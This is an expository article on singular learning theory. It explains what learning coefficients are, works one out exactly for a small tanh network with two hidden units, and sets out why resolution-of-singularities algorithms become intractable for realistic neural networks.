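# Why exact learning coefficients cannot be computed for realistic neural networks

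## What is a learning coefficient?

The learning coefficient, written λ, is a positive rational number that measures how complex a statistical model is relative to the process that generates its data. It is the central quantity of singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed from the late 1990s onward. Statisticians ordinarily measure a model's complexity as half its number of parameters. This is misleading for neural networks, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so singular learning theory uses λ instead. A procedure from algebraic geometry can in principle compute λ exactly, but mathematicians have completed the calculation only for small or idealized models. Researchers who work with larger networks estimate λ by sampling.

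### The model, the truth and the prior

A learning coefficient is defined for a particular combination of model, truth and prior. The model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a set W. Each w is a list of d real numbers. The truth q(x) is the distribution that produces the data, which nobody knows in practice. The prior φ(w) is a weighting of the parameters that the statistician chooses before seeing any data. For a neural network, w holds the weights and biases, and the model describes the output y given an input x. Usually y is the network's output f(x, w) plus Gaussian noise.

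The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model at w lies from the truth:

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx.

K(w) is never negative, and it is zero only where the model reproduces the truth. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², K(w) is the mean squared difference between f(x, w) and the true function, divided by 2σ². The loss averaged over unlimited data, L(w), differs from K(w) only by a constant, so the two have the same minima. The truth is realizable if K(w) = 0 for some parameter w. Otherwise, K has a positive minimum, and the formulas below apply after subtracting that minimum from K.

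The parameters at which K takes its minimum form the zero set W₀. Its shape can be complicated even for a tiny network. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) considers a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, whose activation function raises its input to a power. When the power is 2, f(x, w) = b(ax)². If the true function is 3x², W₀ is the curve b = 3/a². Doubling a and quartering b, for example, leaves the function unchanged. If the true function is zero, W₀ consists of the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin.

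Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how much the distribution changes as w moves in each direction. At a parameter that reproduces the truth, it equals the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of K. All other models are singular. Models with layers or hidden variables, such as neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models, are generally singular.

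### The volume law

Pick a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. In a regular model K is shaped like a bowl around a single minimum and grows with the square of the distance in every direction. The parameters within tolerance fill an ellipsoid whose radii shrink like √ε, so with d parameters the volume shrinks like ε^(d/2). Watanabe found the law that covers singular models as well:

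V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here c is a constant, the exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and its multiplicity m is an integer between 1 and d. A smaller λ means that more parameters fit almost perfectly.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate the law with two functions of two parameters. For K = w₁² + w₂², the region K ≤ ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, which is d/2, the value for a regular model. The second function, K = w₁²w₂⁴, is up to a constant the loss of the squaring network when the true function is zero, with w₁ = b and w₂ = a. Here the region K ≤ ε is a cross around the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. Within the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, |w₁| can be at most the smaller of √ε/w₂² and 1, and integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates as ε shrinks,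 so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the disc has an area of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and the cross about 0.08, which is roughly two and a half million times larger.

Both examples have m = 1. For K = w₁²w₂², the same integration gives 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). Here λ = 1/2, and the logarithm shows that the multiplicity m is 2.

When m = 1, λ can also be read as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter region after halving an already small error tolerance.

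The Hessian alone determines the exponent only in some cases. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online introduction to the theory, explains that λ is half the number of directions in which K curves upward if the remaining directions are entirely free and can be discarded. This method fails for K = w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, where every second derivative vanishes. The count of curved directions is zero, although K is not constant near that point. In such cases the exponent depends on higher-order terms and how they combine, so calculating it requires algebraic geometry.

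### What λ controls

Bayesian statisticians compare models by their marginal likelihood, the probability that a model and its prior together assign to the observed data. Its negative logarithm is the free energy,

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where n is the number of data points and L_n(w) is the average loss on them. A lower free energy means a better-supported model. The main theorem of singular learning theory, as Watanabe states it, is the expansion

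F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1),

where w₀ is any parameter in W₀ and the last term stays bounded in probability as n grows.

A rough argument connects this to volumes. Apart from the factor exp(−nL_n(w₀)), the integral behaves like the integral of exp(−nK(w)). That integrand is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is well above it, so the integral is about V(1/n), which scales as n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm gives the two middle terms, λ log n and −(m−1) log log n. A proof must also control the random difference between L_n and its average.

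In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the expansion reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes a model by (d/2) log n for its d parameters. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, show by simulation how far off this penalty can be. Their model is a mixture of two normal distributions with known variance and three unknown parameters: the two means and the mixing weight. They drew 200 samples at each of several sizes between 50 and 100, computed the marginal likelihoods relative to the likelihood under the truth, and plotted twice the average logarithm against log n. The slope should be −2λ. When the data came from a two-component mixture, the slope was −2.98, close to the −3 that three parameters imply. When the data came from a single normal distribution, it was −1.62, close to the −1.5 that follows from the exact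 value λ = 3/4. The samples are small for testing an asymptotic formula, but the parameter count clearly predicts the wrong slope in the second case.

An excessive penalty biases the comparison toward models that are too small. Drton and Plummer point to simulations of reduced-rank regression, a linear regression whose coefficient matrix has limited rank, in which BIC tended to choose too low a rank. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that in factor analysis, under explicit assumptions, BIC still finds the smallest adequate model as the data grow. However, λ is needed to approximate the marginal likelihood, which is a different task from picking that model in the limit.

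The learning coefficient λ also affects prediction error. Averaging a model's predictions over the Bayesian posterior gives an expected error about λ/n above the lowest achievable error, according to *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024). A singular model with many parameters can therefore have as little excess error as a regular model with only a few.

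### Local and global values

The volume law also holds in a small neighbourhood of a chosen minimum w*. The exponent there is the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ(w*). Lau and colleagues define it for any local minimum of L, including one whose loss is higher than the best achievable. This makes the LLC well suited to a trained network, which is a single point in parameter space.

Different points of W₀ can have different local coefficients. In the squaring network with a zero true function, K is proportional to b²a⁴. Near a point with b = 0 and a ≠ 0, the factor a⁴ is almost constant, so K behaves like b² and the local coefficient is 1/2. At any point with a = 0, including the origin, the local coefficient is 1/4.

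The global λ is the smallest local value over W₀. If we cover W₀ with finitely many small neighbourhoods and add up their volumes, the neighbourhoods with the smallest exponent supply almost all of the total as ε shrinks, because ε^(1/4) becomes far larger than ε^(1/2). A global calculation therefore has to find the most degenerate point of W₀. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) describes finding this point as a difficult problem in its own right.

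### Why λ is rational

Algebraic geometers know the same number as the real log canonical threshold (RLCT) of K. They define it for real analytic functions, those that equal a convergent power series near every point. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that any such function has a resolution of singularities: a change of variables w = g(u), spread over several coordinate patches or charts, that turns the function into a single product of powers in each chart. Watanabe applied the theorem to K. In every chart, up to factors that never vanish,

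K(g(u)) = u₁^k₁ … u_d^k_d, with Jacobian determinant u₁^h₁ … u_d^h_d,

where the k_i and h_i are non-negative integers. This is the normal crossing form. If the prior is positive on W₀, then

λ = the smallest value of (h_i + 1)/k_i over all coordinates and all charts,

leaving out coordinates with k_i = 0. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in any one chart that attain this minimum. A ratio of integers is rational, so λ is too.

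The formula comes from the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw. In a chart, apart from factors that don't affect the result, the integral is a product of integrals of u_i^(k_i z + h_i) from 0 to 1. Each equals 1/(k_i z + h_i + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −(h_i + 1)/k_i. The largest such pole of ζ is −λ, and its order is m. A standard transform converts this pole into the volume law. Every resolution of K gives the same λ and m.

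The function w₁²w₂⁴ is in normal crossing form with h₁ = h₂ = 0, so λ = min(1/2, 1/4) = 1/4. The function w₁² + w₂² is not in this form, so it needs one blow-up, which replaces a point with the set of directions leading out of it. The result is u₁² times a non-vanishing factor, with Jacobian u₁, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Both answers agree with two rules in Watanabe's 2024 review: for functions of separate variables, the coefficient of a sum is the sum of the coefficients, and the coefficient of a product is the smaller coefficient.

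If the prior is positive, λ is at most d/2, and it is strictly smaller if the Hessian is degenerate at some point of W₀. A prior that vanishes at the singularities, as Jeffreys' prior does, can raise λ to d/2 or above. Published values follow different conventions. Watanabe writes the exponents of K as 2k_i, and Lin and Graziani use thresholds of ideals, which are twice the learning coefficient.

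### What the theory assumes

Watanabe proves the free energy expansion for independent draws from a fixed distribution, under four conditions. The parameter set W is compact, and analytic functions define its boundary. The prior is the product of a non-negative analytic function and a smooth positive one. The log likelihood ratio, log [p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)], is an analytic function of w and satisfies a bound on its moments. Finally, the ratio has relatively finite variance, which means that near W₀ its average is at least a fixed multiple of the average of its square. This condition ensures that random variation in the data cannot outweigh the small average differences between nearly optimal parameters.

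The variance condition holds if the truth is realizable or regular. It generally fails if the truth is both unrealizable and singular for the model, and the free energy can then grow in a different way. Networks trained on real data plausibly belong to this second case, and Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for their own experiments on such data. The condition is needed only to relate λ to the free energy, so the volume exponent does not depend on it. Analyticity matters for both the volume exponent and the relation to the free energy, and some common activation functions are not analytic.

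The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Mixtures of normal distributions, for instance, do not strictly satisfy them, but Drton and Plummer note that suitable analytic bounds on the likelihood ratio extend the result to mixtures with a known common variance.

### Why an exact value matters

Sampling estimates need to be checked against known values. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks, which have no activation function, because these were the most realistic networks with known coefficients. They had no true value for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they could not calibrate those estimates and relied on comparing them between training runs. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give calibration as one motive for their exact algorithm,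 which handles models with two parameters.

Model comparison is the older reason for computing learning coefficients. Drton and Plummer's sBIC, a corrected version of BIC, requires each candidate model's coefficient for every simpler model it contains that might be the truth. The marginal likelihood scales as n^(−λ), where n is the number of data points, so with a million data points an error of 1/2 in one model's λ changes the odds between two models by a factor of a thousand. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), broadly applicable formulas for these coefficients are still largely unknown even for three-layer networks with analytic activation functions.

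## How is one worked out exactly for a small network?

A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough for a complete calculation by hand, and it already needs every step of the general method. Its output is

f(x, w) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped activation function. The parameter w has four entries: the input weights b₁ and b₂ and the output weights a₁ and a₂. Suppose that the true function is zero, so that the data are pure noise and both units are redundant. Suppose also that the noise has variance 1 and that the inputs spread over an interval, say uniformly from −1 to 1. Then K(w) is half the average of f(x, w)² over the inputs. A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2. The answer here is 2/3.

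### Where the network computes zero

The network can output zero for every x in several ways. Both output weights can be zero, both input weights can be zero, or the output weight of one unit and the input weight of the other can be zero. The two units can also cancel each other, for example when b₁ = b₂ and a₁ = −a₂. Each condition fixes two of the four parameters, so W₀ consists of two-dimensional sheets that cross one another.

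The local coefficient is easy to find on most of the sheets. If b₁ and b₂ are non-zero and differ in absolute value, tanh(b₁x) and tanh(b₂x) are not multiples of each other, so the units cannot cancel. Near a₁ = a₂ = 0, K then behaves like a₁² + a₂², and the local coefficient is 1. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, proves a general theorem that gives the same value at every zero where at least one input weight is non-zero.

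The sheet b₁ = b₂ = 0 is more degenerate. Since tanh z ≈ z for small z, units with tiny input weights are almost linear, and two almost linear units can nearly cancel in many more ways. The global minimum of the local coefficient therefore lies on this sheet, and the calculation starts at the origin, where all four weights are zero.

### Replacing K by a sum of squares

The first step removes the integral over inputs. The power series

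tanh z = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …

converges for |z| < π/2, which includes b₁x and b₂x for every input once the input weights are small. Substituting it into the network gives

f(x, w) = s₁x − s₃x³/3 + 2s₅x⁵/15 − …, with s_k = a₁b₁^k + a₂b₂^k.

The output is zero when all the sums s₁, s₃, s₅ and so on vanish. There are infinitely many of them, but the first two determine the rest, because

s₅ = (b₁² + b₂²)s₃ − b₁²b₂²s₁,

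as multiplying out the right-hand side confirms. The same identity with every index raised by two gives s₇ from s₅ and s₃, and so on up the series. In algebraic terms, the higher sums lie in the ideal generated by s₁ and s₃, which is the set of all combinations g₁s₁ + g₃s₃ with analytic functions g₁ and g₃ as coefficients.

Collecting terms turns the output into s₁A(x) + s₃B(x), where A(x) is close to x and B(x) is close to −x³/3 as long as the input weights are small. K is then a quadratic expression in s₁ and s₃. With inputs uniform between −1 and 1, it is close to

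s₁²/6 − s₁s₃/15 + s₃²/126.

This expression is positive unless both sums are zero. The reason is that x and x³ are not proportional on an interval, so the linear part of the output cannot cancel the cubic part. Near the origin, then,

c₁(s₁² + s₃²) ≤ K(w) ≤ c₂(s₁² + s₃²)

for two positive constants; c₁ = 0.001 and c₂ = 0.2 will do. Such constants only rescale the tolerance ε in the volume law and leave the exponent alone. K and s₁² + s₃² therefore have the same learning coefficient, and a polynomial has taken the place of an integral.

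Lin proves a general form of this replacement. Whenever K lies between two constant multiples of a sum of squared analytic functions, λ depends only on the ideal that those functions generate, so any other set of generators gives the same λ. Aoyagi gives a one-line proof: if every function in one list is a combination of the functions in another, the sum of squares of the first list is at most a constant times the sum of squares of the second. The next step uses this result to change generators.

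### Blowing up the input weights

The polynomial s₁² + s₃² is not yet in normal crossing form. A blow-up brings it closer.

Blowing up a plane at a point is like changing to polar coordinates, but it uses the slope of a line instead of its angle. In the (b₁, b₂) plane, set b₂ = s and b₁ = st. Here t = b₁/b₂ gives the direction from the origin, and s gives the position along that direction. This chart misses the direction in which b₂ = 0, so a second chart, with b₁ = s and b₂ = st, covers it. With t between −1 and 1 in both charts, the first covers the points with |b₁| ≤ |b₂| and the second covers those with |b₂| ≤ |b₁|. The change of coordinates is reversible away from the origin, but the origin becomes the line s = 0, with one point for each direction. The area element db₁db₂ becomes |s| ds dt, just as it becomes r dr dθ in polar coordinates, so the Jacobian is s up to sign.

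Hirose (2023) states the general rule in *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds*. A blow-up centred where r of the coordinates vanish has r charts. In each chart, one of the r coordinates stays the same, and each of the other r − 1 becomes that coordinate times a new one. The Jacobian is the retained coordinate to the power r − 1.

For the two-unit network the centre is b₁ = b₂ = 0, and the output weights stay as they are. In the first chart,

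s₁ = s(a₂ + a₁t) and s₃ = s³(a₂ + a₁t³).

The blow-up has pulled out powers of s, but the brackets still mix several coordinates. A substitution now simplifies them: let a′ = a₂ + a₁t take the place of a₂. Its Jacobian is 1, and it gives

s₁ = sa′ and s₃ = s³(a′ − a₁t(1 − t²)).

Subtracting s² times s₁ from s₃ does not change the ideal, and it leaves −s³a₁t(1 − t²) as the second generator. Up to constant factors, K is therefore

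s²(a′² + a₁²t²(1 − t²)²s⁴).

Near t = 0 the factor (1 − t²)² is close to 1 and drops out, which leaves

s²(a′² + a₁²t²s⁴), with Jacobian s.

The values t = 1 and t = −1 need separate treatment because 1 − t² is zero there. The expression has the same form near these values as it does near t = 0, with t replaced by 1 − t near t = 1 and by 1 + t near t = −1. In directions where t is not 0, 1 or −1, t(1 − t²) is non-zero, so it and its square can be dropped.

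### Reading off the coefficient

The bracket still contains two terms, and which is larger depends on how a′ compares with s². Further blow-ups separate the cases, starting with one centred at a′ = s = 0. In the chart s = a′r, the expression becomes a′⁴r² times a factor that never vanishes, so this chart is finished. In the chart a′ = su, it becomes s⁴(u² + a₁²t²s²), which needs one more blow-up at u = s = 0. Hirose describes such a sequence as a tree in which every unfinished chart branches into new ones and the leaves are charts in normal crossing form.

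The table lists the outcome. Its last column gives the ratios (h + 1)/k from the normal crossing formula.

| Substitution | K, up to non-vanishing factors | Jacobian | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = a′r | a′⁴r² | a′²r | 3/4 for a′, 1 for r |
| a′ = u²r, s = ur | u⁶r⁴ | u³r² | 2/3 for u, 3/4 for r |
| a′ = s²v | s⁶(v² + a₁²t²) | s³ | 2/3 for s |

Only the last row still contains a sum. Its bracket does not involve s, and two more blow-ups, first at v = a₁ = 0 and then at the remaining crossing, turn it into a monomial. Every coordinate that they introduce has the ratio 2/2 = 1. The smallest ratio anywhere is thus 2/3. No chart attains it in more than one coordinate, so the multiplicity m is 1. The second chart of the first blow-up, with b₁ = s and b₂ = st, repeats the calculation with the two units exchanged. Hence

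λ = 2/3.

A shorter calculation confirms the value at other points of the same sheet. At a point where b₁ = b₂ = 0 but a₁ is not zero, s₁ can replace b₁ as a coordinate. Removing multiples of s₁ from s₃ leaves a₂b₂³(1 − a₂²/a₁²). Unless a₂ is 0, a₁ or −a₁, the factors multiplying b₂³ are nonzero, so K behaves like s₁² + b₂⁶. The two terms share no variables, so their learning coefficients add to give 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

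To see what kind of parameters fill this volume, let ε be 10⁻⁶ and take input weights of size up to about 0.1. The cubic part of the output is then of order 0.1³ = 0.001 whatever the output weights are, and its square is of order ε. The two terms of the linear part are larger, so they must nearly cancel, leaving a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ no larger than about 0.001. Since the input weights are of order 0.1, this confines one combination of the output weights to a width of about 0.01 and leaves the other combination free. The volume is of order 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, which is ε^(2/3). A regular model with four parameters would have a volume of order ε² = 10⁻¹².

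### Any number of hidden units

The same reasoning extends to H hidden units, still with one input and a true function of zero. The sums become s_k = a₁b₁^k + … + a_Hb_H^k. A longer version of the identity for s₅ expresses every higher sum in terms of the first H odd ones, so K is equivalent to s₁² + s₃² + … + s²_{2H−1}.

To estimate the volume, choose an integer j from 0 to H and let the input weights have size up to δ = ε^(1/(4j+2)). All sums from s_{2j+1} onward are then at most of order δ^(2j+1) = √ε without any help from the output weights. The first j sums are too large and have to cancel. The sum s₁ has natural size δ, so one combination of output weights must shrink by a factor δ^(2j) to bring it down to √ε. For s₃ the factor is δ^(2j−2), and the last of the j sums needs δ². These exponents add up to j² + j. The H input weights contribute another δ^H. The total volume is of order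 δ^(H+j²+j), or in terms of ε,

ε^((H + j² + j)/(4j + 2)).

Every choice of j describes a region that really exists, so λ can be no larger than any of these exponents. Comparing neighbouring values of j shows that the exponent falls as long as j² ≤ H and rises afterwards. For H = 2 the candidates are 1, 2/3 and 4/5, and the smallest is the value from the full resolution. The general result is

λ = (H + j² + j)/(4j + 2), where j is the largest integer with j² ≤ H.

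This formula comes from a 2005 paper by Aoyagi and Watanabe, *Resolution of Singularities and the Generalization Error with Bayesian Estimation*. Aoyagi's 2008 theorem generalizes it to several outputs and other activation functions. *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2010) also gives the multiplicity m, which is 2 when H is a perfect square and 1 otherwise. For H = 1, this yields λ = 1/2 and m = 2, which matches the earlier example w₁²w₂² because K is then equivalent to a₁²b₁².

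*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* restates the counting as a shopping problem. A customer has a budget of H, one unit of money for each redundant input weight, and can buy one item at each of the prices 1, 3, 5 and so on, starting with the cheapest. Fractions of an item are allowed, and the number of items bought is 2λ. With H = 2, the customer buys the first item and a third of the second, so 2λ = 4/3. With H = 4, the customer buys exactly two items, so 2λ = 2. Perfect squares matter because the first j odd numbers add up to j², so a budget of j² buys exactly j items.

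λ is exactly √H/2 when H is a perfect square, and close to √H/2 otherwise. The network has 2H parameters, so d/2 is H. With 100 hidden units, λ is 5 and d/2 is 100. Adding one more unit raises λ by 1/(4j + 2), which is 1/42 at that size, whereas the BIC penalty rises as if λ had grown by 1. The spare units in a large network that learns nothing therefore add very little to its free energy.

The volume count proves only that λ is at most the value in the formula. To prove the lower bound, one must also show that no other region near the zero set is larger. The count assumes that the output weights can be recombined so that each combination controls one sum. After the first blow-up, this requires an invertible matrix whose entries are odd powers of the directions t₁, …, t_H. The matrix is not invertible when a direction is zero or when two directions are equal or opposite. With two units, these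 exceptional directions were t = 0, 1 and −1, and in the resolution they added only ratios of 1. With more units, the exceptional sets intersect in many ways, and each intersection could in principle give a smaller ratio.

This does happen in closely related models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients* applies its counting rule to a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no activation function, where the target is the zero function. The rule gives 2, but the exact value is 3/2. For tanh networks with one input, Aoyagi gets the exact value by choosing better generators. Ordering the input weights by size and recombining the sums gives a triangular system, in which the first generator involves all H units, the second leaves out the first unit, and the last contains only a_H, multiplied by b_H and by the differences b_H² − b_i². Recursive blow-ups then deal with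 one unit at a time, including the exceptional directions.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients* also works through a larger example, a network with four tanh units whose true function is a single tanh unit. At the parameter where the three spare units have zero weights, its blow-ups produce the candidate values 5/2, 2, 19/10, 15/8 and 11/6. The smallest is 11/6. The two weights of the unit in use behave like regular parameters and contribute 1 to this value, and the three spare units contribute 5/6, the formula's value for H = 3.

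### What the calculation relied on

The derivation started from a known true function, zero, so the conditions for a perfect fit were s₁ = s₃ = 0 and W₀ could be written down in advance. A different true function changes these equations and usually the coefficient, and for real data nobody can write the equations down.

The calculation also needed a convergent power series. The series for tanh turned a statement about functions into one about a list of coefficients, and the ideal reduced that list to two entries. An activation function with a kink at zero, such as the widely used rectified linear unit (ReLU), has no convergent power series around zero.

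The list of sums was short because the input was one-dimensional, which gives only one cubic term, x³, and so one sum s₃. With N inputs there is a separate cubic sum for every product of three input coordinates, N(N+1)(N+2)/6 in all. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels that is about 80 million cubic sums, not counting higher-order terms. Hirose lists exact formulas for every H when there is one input, but only up to H = 4 when there are several, even if N is modest. For larger networks with several inputs, Aoyagi (2010) proves upper bounds and conjectures that they are exact.

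The calculation also depended on a fortunate choice of coordinates. A common shortcut bounds λ using the Newton polyhedron, a geometric figure built from a polynomial's exponents. Lin proves that the bound is exact when monomials generate the ideal. Applied to s₁² + s₃² in the original weights, the shortcut gives only λ ≤ 1. After the blow-up and the substitution a′ = a₂ + a₁t, the generators are the monomials sa′ and s³a₁t, and the shortcut gives 2/3. Hirose shows the same sensitivity to coordinates in a simpler case. The exponents of w₁⁴w₂² give the correct value 1/4, but after a change to the sum and difference of the two variables, the new polynomial's exponents give 1/3. The substitution was easy to find here because the output is linear in a₁ and a₂, so cancelling the linear part meant solving one linear equation. In a deeper network, the weights of successive layers multiply one another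 inside the activation functions, and no comparable substitution is obvious. General resolution algorithms do not need one, but they require more computation.

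## Why does the calculation grow so fast with the number of parameters?

Adding parameters slows down the general algorithms based on Hironaka's theorem because each blow-up can produce more charts and the polynomials in the charts become larger. The best general guarantee on the algorithms' running time is far too weak to be useful in practice. A known shortcut for the version of the problem over the complex numbers does not work for real-valued losses.

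### Counting the charts

Blowing up a centre where c coordinates vanish produces c charts, so r rounds of such blow-ups can produce c^r charts. With c = 10 and r = 6, that is a million charts, each with its own version of K to simplify. Skipping even one can make the calculated value of λ too large.

The real number is often much smaller, partly because many charts reach normal crossing form early. If nine out of ten charts finish in every round, there are only 55 charts after six rounds. This happened in the two-unit tanh network, where each of the two blow-ups after the first produced two charts, one of them in normal crossing form.

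Symmetry also reduces the work. Exchanging two hidden units leaves K unchanged, so charts that differ only by such an exchange have the same ratios. *Effective Hironaka resolution and its complexity* (Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2012) proves that a standard form of Hironaka's algorithm respects every symmetry of its input. Suppose that permuting ten hidden units permutes the ten coordinates of every centre. Each of the million charts corresponds to a sequence of six choices among ten labels. If sequences that differ only by relabelling the units count as one type, there are 203 types.

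Ten hidden units have 10! permutations, about 3.6 million, so symmetry can divide the number of charts by at most that factor, whereas each further round can multiply it by ten. Near a parameter where all the hidden units have different weights, permutations don't reduce the number of charts at all, because each of them moves that parameter somewhere else.

Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic resolution via weighted blowings up*, counted the blow-ups and charts that different programs needed for 18 polynomials in two to four variables. One program implemented Villamayor's algorithm, a constructive version of Hironaka's method, in the computer algebra system Singular. It needed 5 blow-ups and 2 final charts for x⁵ + x³y³ + y⁷, which has two variables, and 61 blow-ups and 65 final charts for x² + y³ + z⁵, which has three. For x² − y₁y₂y₃, which has four variables but only two terms, it needed 166 blow-ups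 and 198 final charts.

These counts can exceed the number of blow-ups needed to compute λ, because the program is designed to make the zero set smooth. It used 7 blow-ups on xyz, which needs none because λ can be read directly from a monomial.

### Choosing the centres

The number of charts depends heavily on which centres the algorithm blows up. Bérczi, Fan and Zeng (2023), in *An ML approach to resolution of singularities*, treat the choice as a two-player game in which a winning strategy for the first player gives a resolution, and train reinforcement learning agents to play it. In some domains, the trained agents needed fewer polynomial additions than the best existing selection rules.

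A rule that works for every polynomial also has to break ties. The two-unit calculation led to the expression v² + a₁²t², which is zero along two lines, the a₁-axis and the t-axis. A person can pick either line as the next centre, but the expression is symmetric in a₁ and t, so it gives a rule no basis for choosing between them. Blowing up the point where the lines cross treats both equally, but in the chart v = pt, a₁ = qt it gives t²(p² + q²t²), which is the same expression with an extra factor of t².

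The tie is now easy to break, because one of the two lines lies in the plane t = 0, which the blow-up has just created. *Streamlining resolution of singularities with weighted blow-ups* (2025) explains that classical algorithms keep a record of earlier blow-ups to break such ties. According to Lee, this record makes each new centre require more computation than the last.

Since 2019 mathematicians have had algorithms that work without a record of earlier blow-ups. They use weighted blow-ups, which scale different coordinates at different rates. In the two-unit network, the substitution a′ = s²v gives a′ twice the weight of s and reaches the ratio 2/3 in one step, where ordinary blow-ups took two. Lee's program for weighted blow-ups resolved x² + y³ + z⁵ with one blow-up and three charts, and x² − y₁y₂y₃ with five blow-ups and ten charts.

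The comparison somewhat overstates the weighted method's advantage for computing λ, because Lee's program stops as soon as the zero set is smooth, which can happen before normal crossing form is reached. The gain is still large, and Hirose connects it to learning coefficients by showing that solving a linear programming problem in a polynomial's exponents gives the best weights for such a blow-up.

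### Recursion on the dimension

Hironaka's algorithm measures the severity of a singular point by its order, the lowest total degree of any term in the power series at that point. At the origin, x² + y³ + z⁵ has order 2. The algorithm reduces the largest order step by step, and for each step it solves a problem with one fewer variable.

Suppose that the largest order is μ. Some partial derivative of order μ − 1 then has a non-zero linear part, so it can serve as a new coordinate u. All nearby points of order μ lie on the hypersurface u = 0, and this stays true after further blow-ups. Now expand the function in powers of u:

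c₀ + c₁u + c₂u² + … + c_μ u^μ,

where c₀, …, c_{μ−1} depend only on the other variables. A point on the hypersurface has order μ exactly when every c_j with j < μ has order at least μ − j there. A question about d variables has become a question about several functions of d − 1 variables. For x² + y³ + z⁵, u is x, and the remaining question is where y³ + z⁵ has order at least 2.

The algorithm then calls itself on the smaller problem. The blow-ups that solve the smaller problem also produce a monomial factor in the original function, and factoring it out leaves a function of lower order. The algorithm repeats the procedure on this function until only a monomial is left.

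The polynomials grow with every call. Each c_j has its own required order, between 1 and μ, and the algorithm brings these requirements to a common scale by raising functions to powers. For μ = 5 the common scale is 5! = 120, and some functions go to the 120th power. If the algorithm starts with l polynomials in n variables, Bierstone and colleagues bound the number of polynomials after this operation by

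μ ((n + 1) l)^(μ!).

For a single polynomial of order 5 in ten variables, the bound already has 126 digits before the algorithm performs its first blow-up. The actual number can be far smaller, but the formula indicates why a worst-case estimate becomes unmanageably large.

In dimension m, the algorithm repeatedly calls the version for dimension m − 1 as the order falls, and each call starts from the enlarged output of the previous one. Each of these calls does the same with the version for dimension m − 2, and so on. Bierstone and colleagues find at most m + 3 nested recursions, and conclude that this number contributes far more to their bound than the complexity of any single operation.

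### The bound and what it means

Bierstone and colleagues express this growth with the Grzegorczyk hierarchy, which classifies functions by how deeply loops must be nested to compute them. Class E² contains the polynomials. Repeating an operation from one class a variable number of times gives a function in the next class. For example, doubling is in E², and starting from 1 and doubling y times gives 2^y, which is in E³. E³ also contains exponentials stacked to any fixed height, such as 2^(2^y).

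Applying the exponential function y times gives a tower of y twos, and this tower function belongs to E⁴. A tower of four twos equals 65,536, and a tower of five equals a number with 19,729 digits. Repeating the tower construction gives a function in E⁵.

The theorem of Bierstone and colleagues bounds the complexity of resolution in dimension m by a function in class E^(m+3). For a loss K, m is the number of parameters, so the bound is in E⁷ for the two-unit network, which has four parameters, and in E¹³ for a model with ten. By comparison, factoring a polynomial takes polynomial time, which is in E².

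This is an upper bound for one algorithm. It doesn't prove that any particular loss needs that many steps, or that λ is hard to compute by other means. A resolution also contains much more information than λ, which is a single ratio.

In low dimensions the bound is very loose. Bierstone and colleagues cite algorithms that resolve curves in polynomial time. Their bound for polynomials in two parameters is in E⁵, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids resolution and needs only polynomially many operations. Special structure can also make the calculation easier in high dimensions. For example, deep linear networks have exact formulas.

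However, a recursion on the number of variables can require as much computation as its upper bound suggests. Bierstone and colleagues compare their result with the complexity of Hilbert's basis theorem, according to which every ideal of polynomials has a finite set of generators. That problem also involves a recursion on the number of variables n. Its complexity is in E^(n+1), and n + 1 cannot be replaced by a smaller number. Bierstone and colleagues give no matching lower bound for resolution.

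### What the software has to handle

*Desingularization in computational applications and experiments* (Frühbis-Krüger, 2013) describes how programs carry out these steps. To blow up a centre given by m equations, a program can introduce m new variables and compute the relations between them using standard bases, which are sets of generators in a form suited to calculation. The computation needed to find a standard basis grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so a long sequence of blow-ups would soon become unmanageable.

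Programs therefore split the space into m separate charts after every blow-up and continue in each one. This keeps the number of variables down, but it produces what Frühbis-Krüger calls an often very large tree of charts. Separate processors can work on different charts in parallel, and the program can discard charts that contain nothing new.

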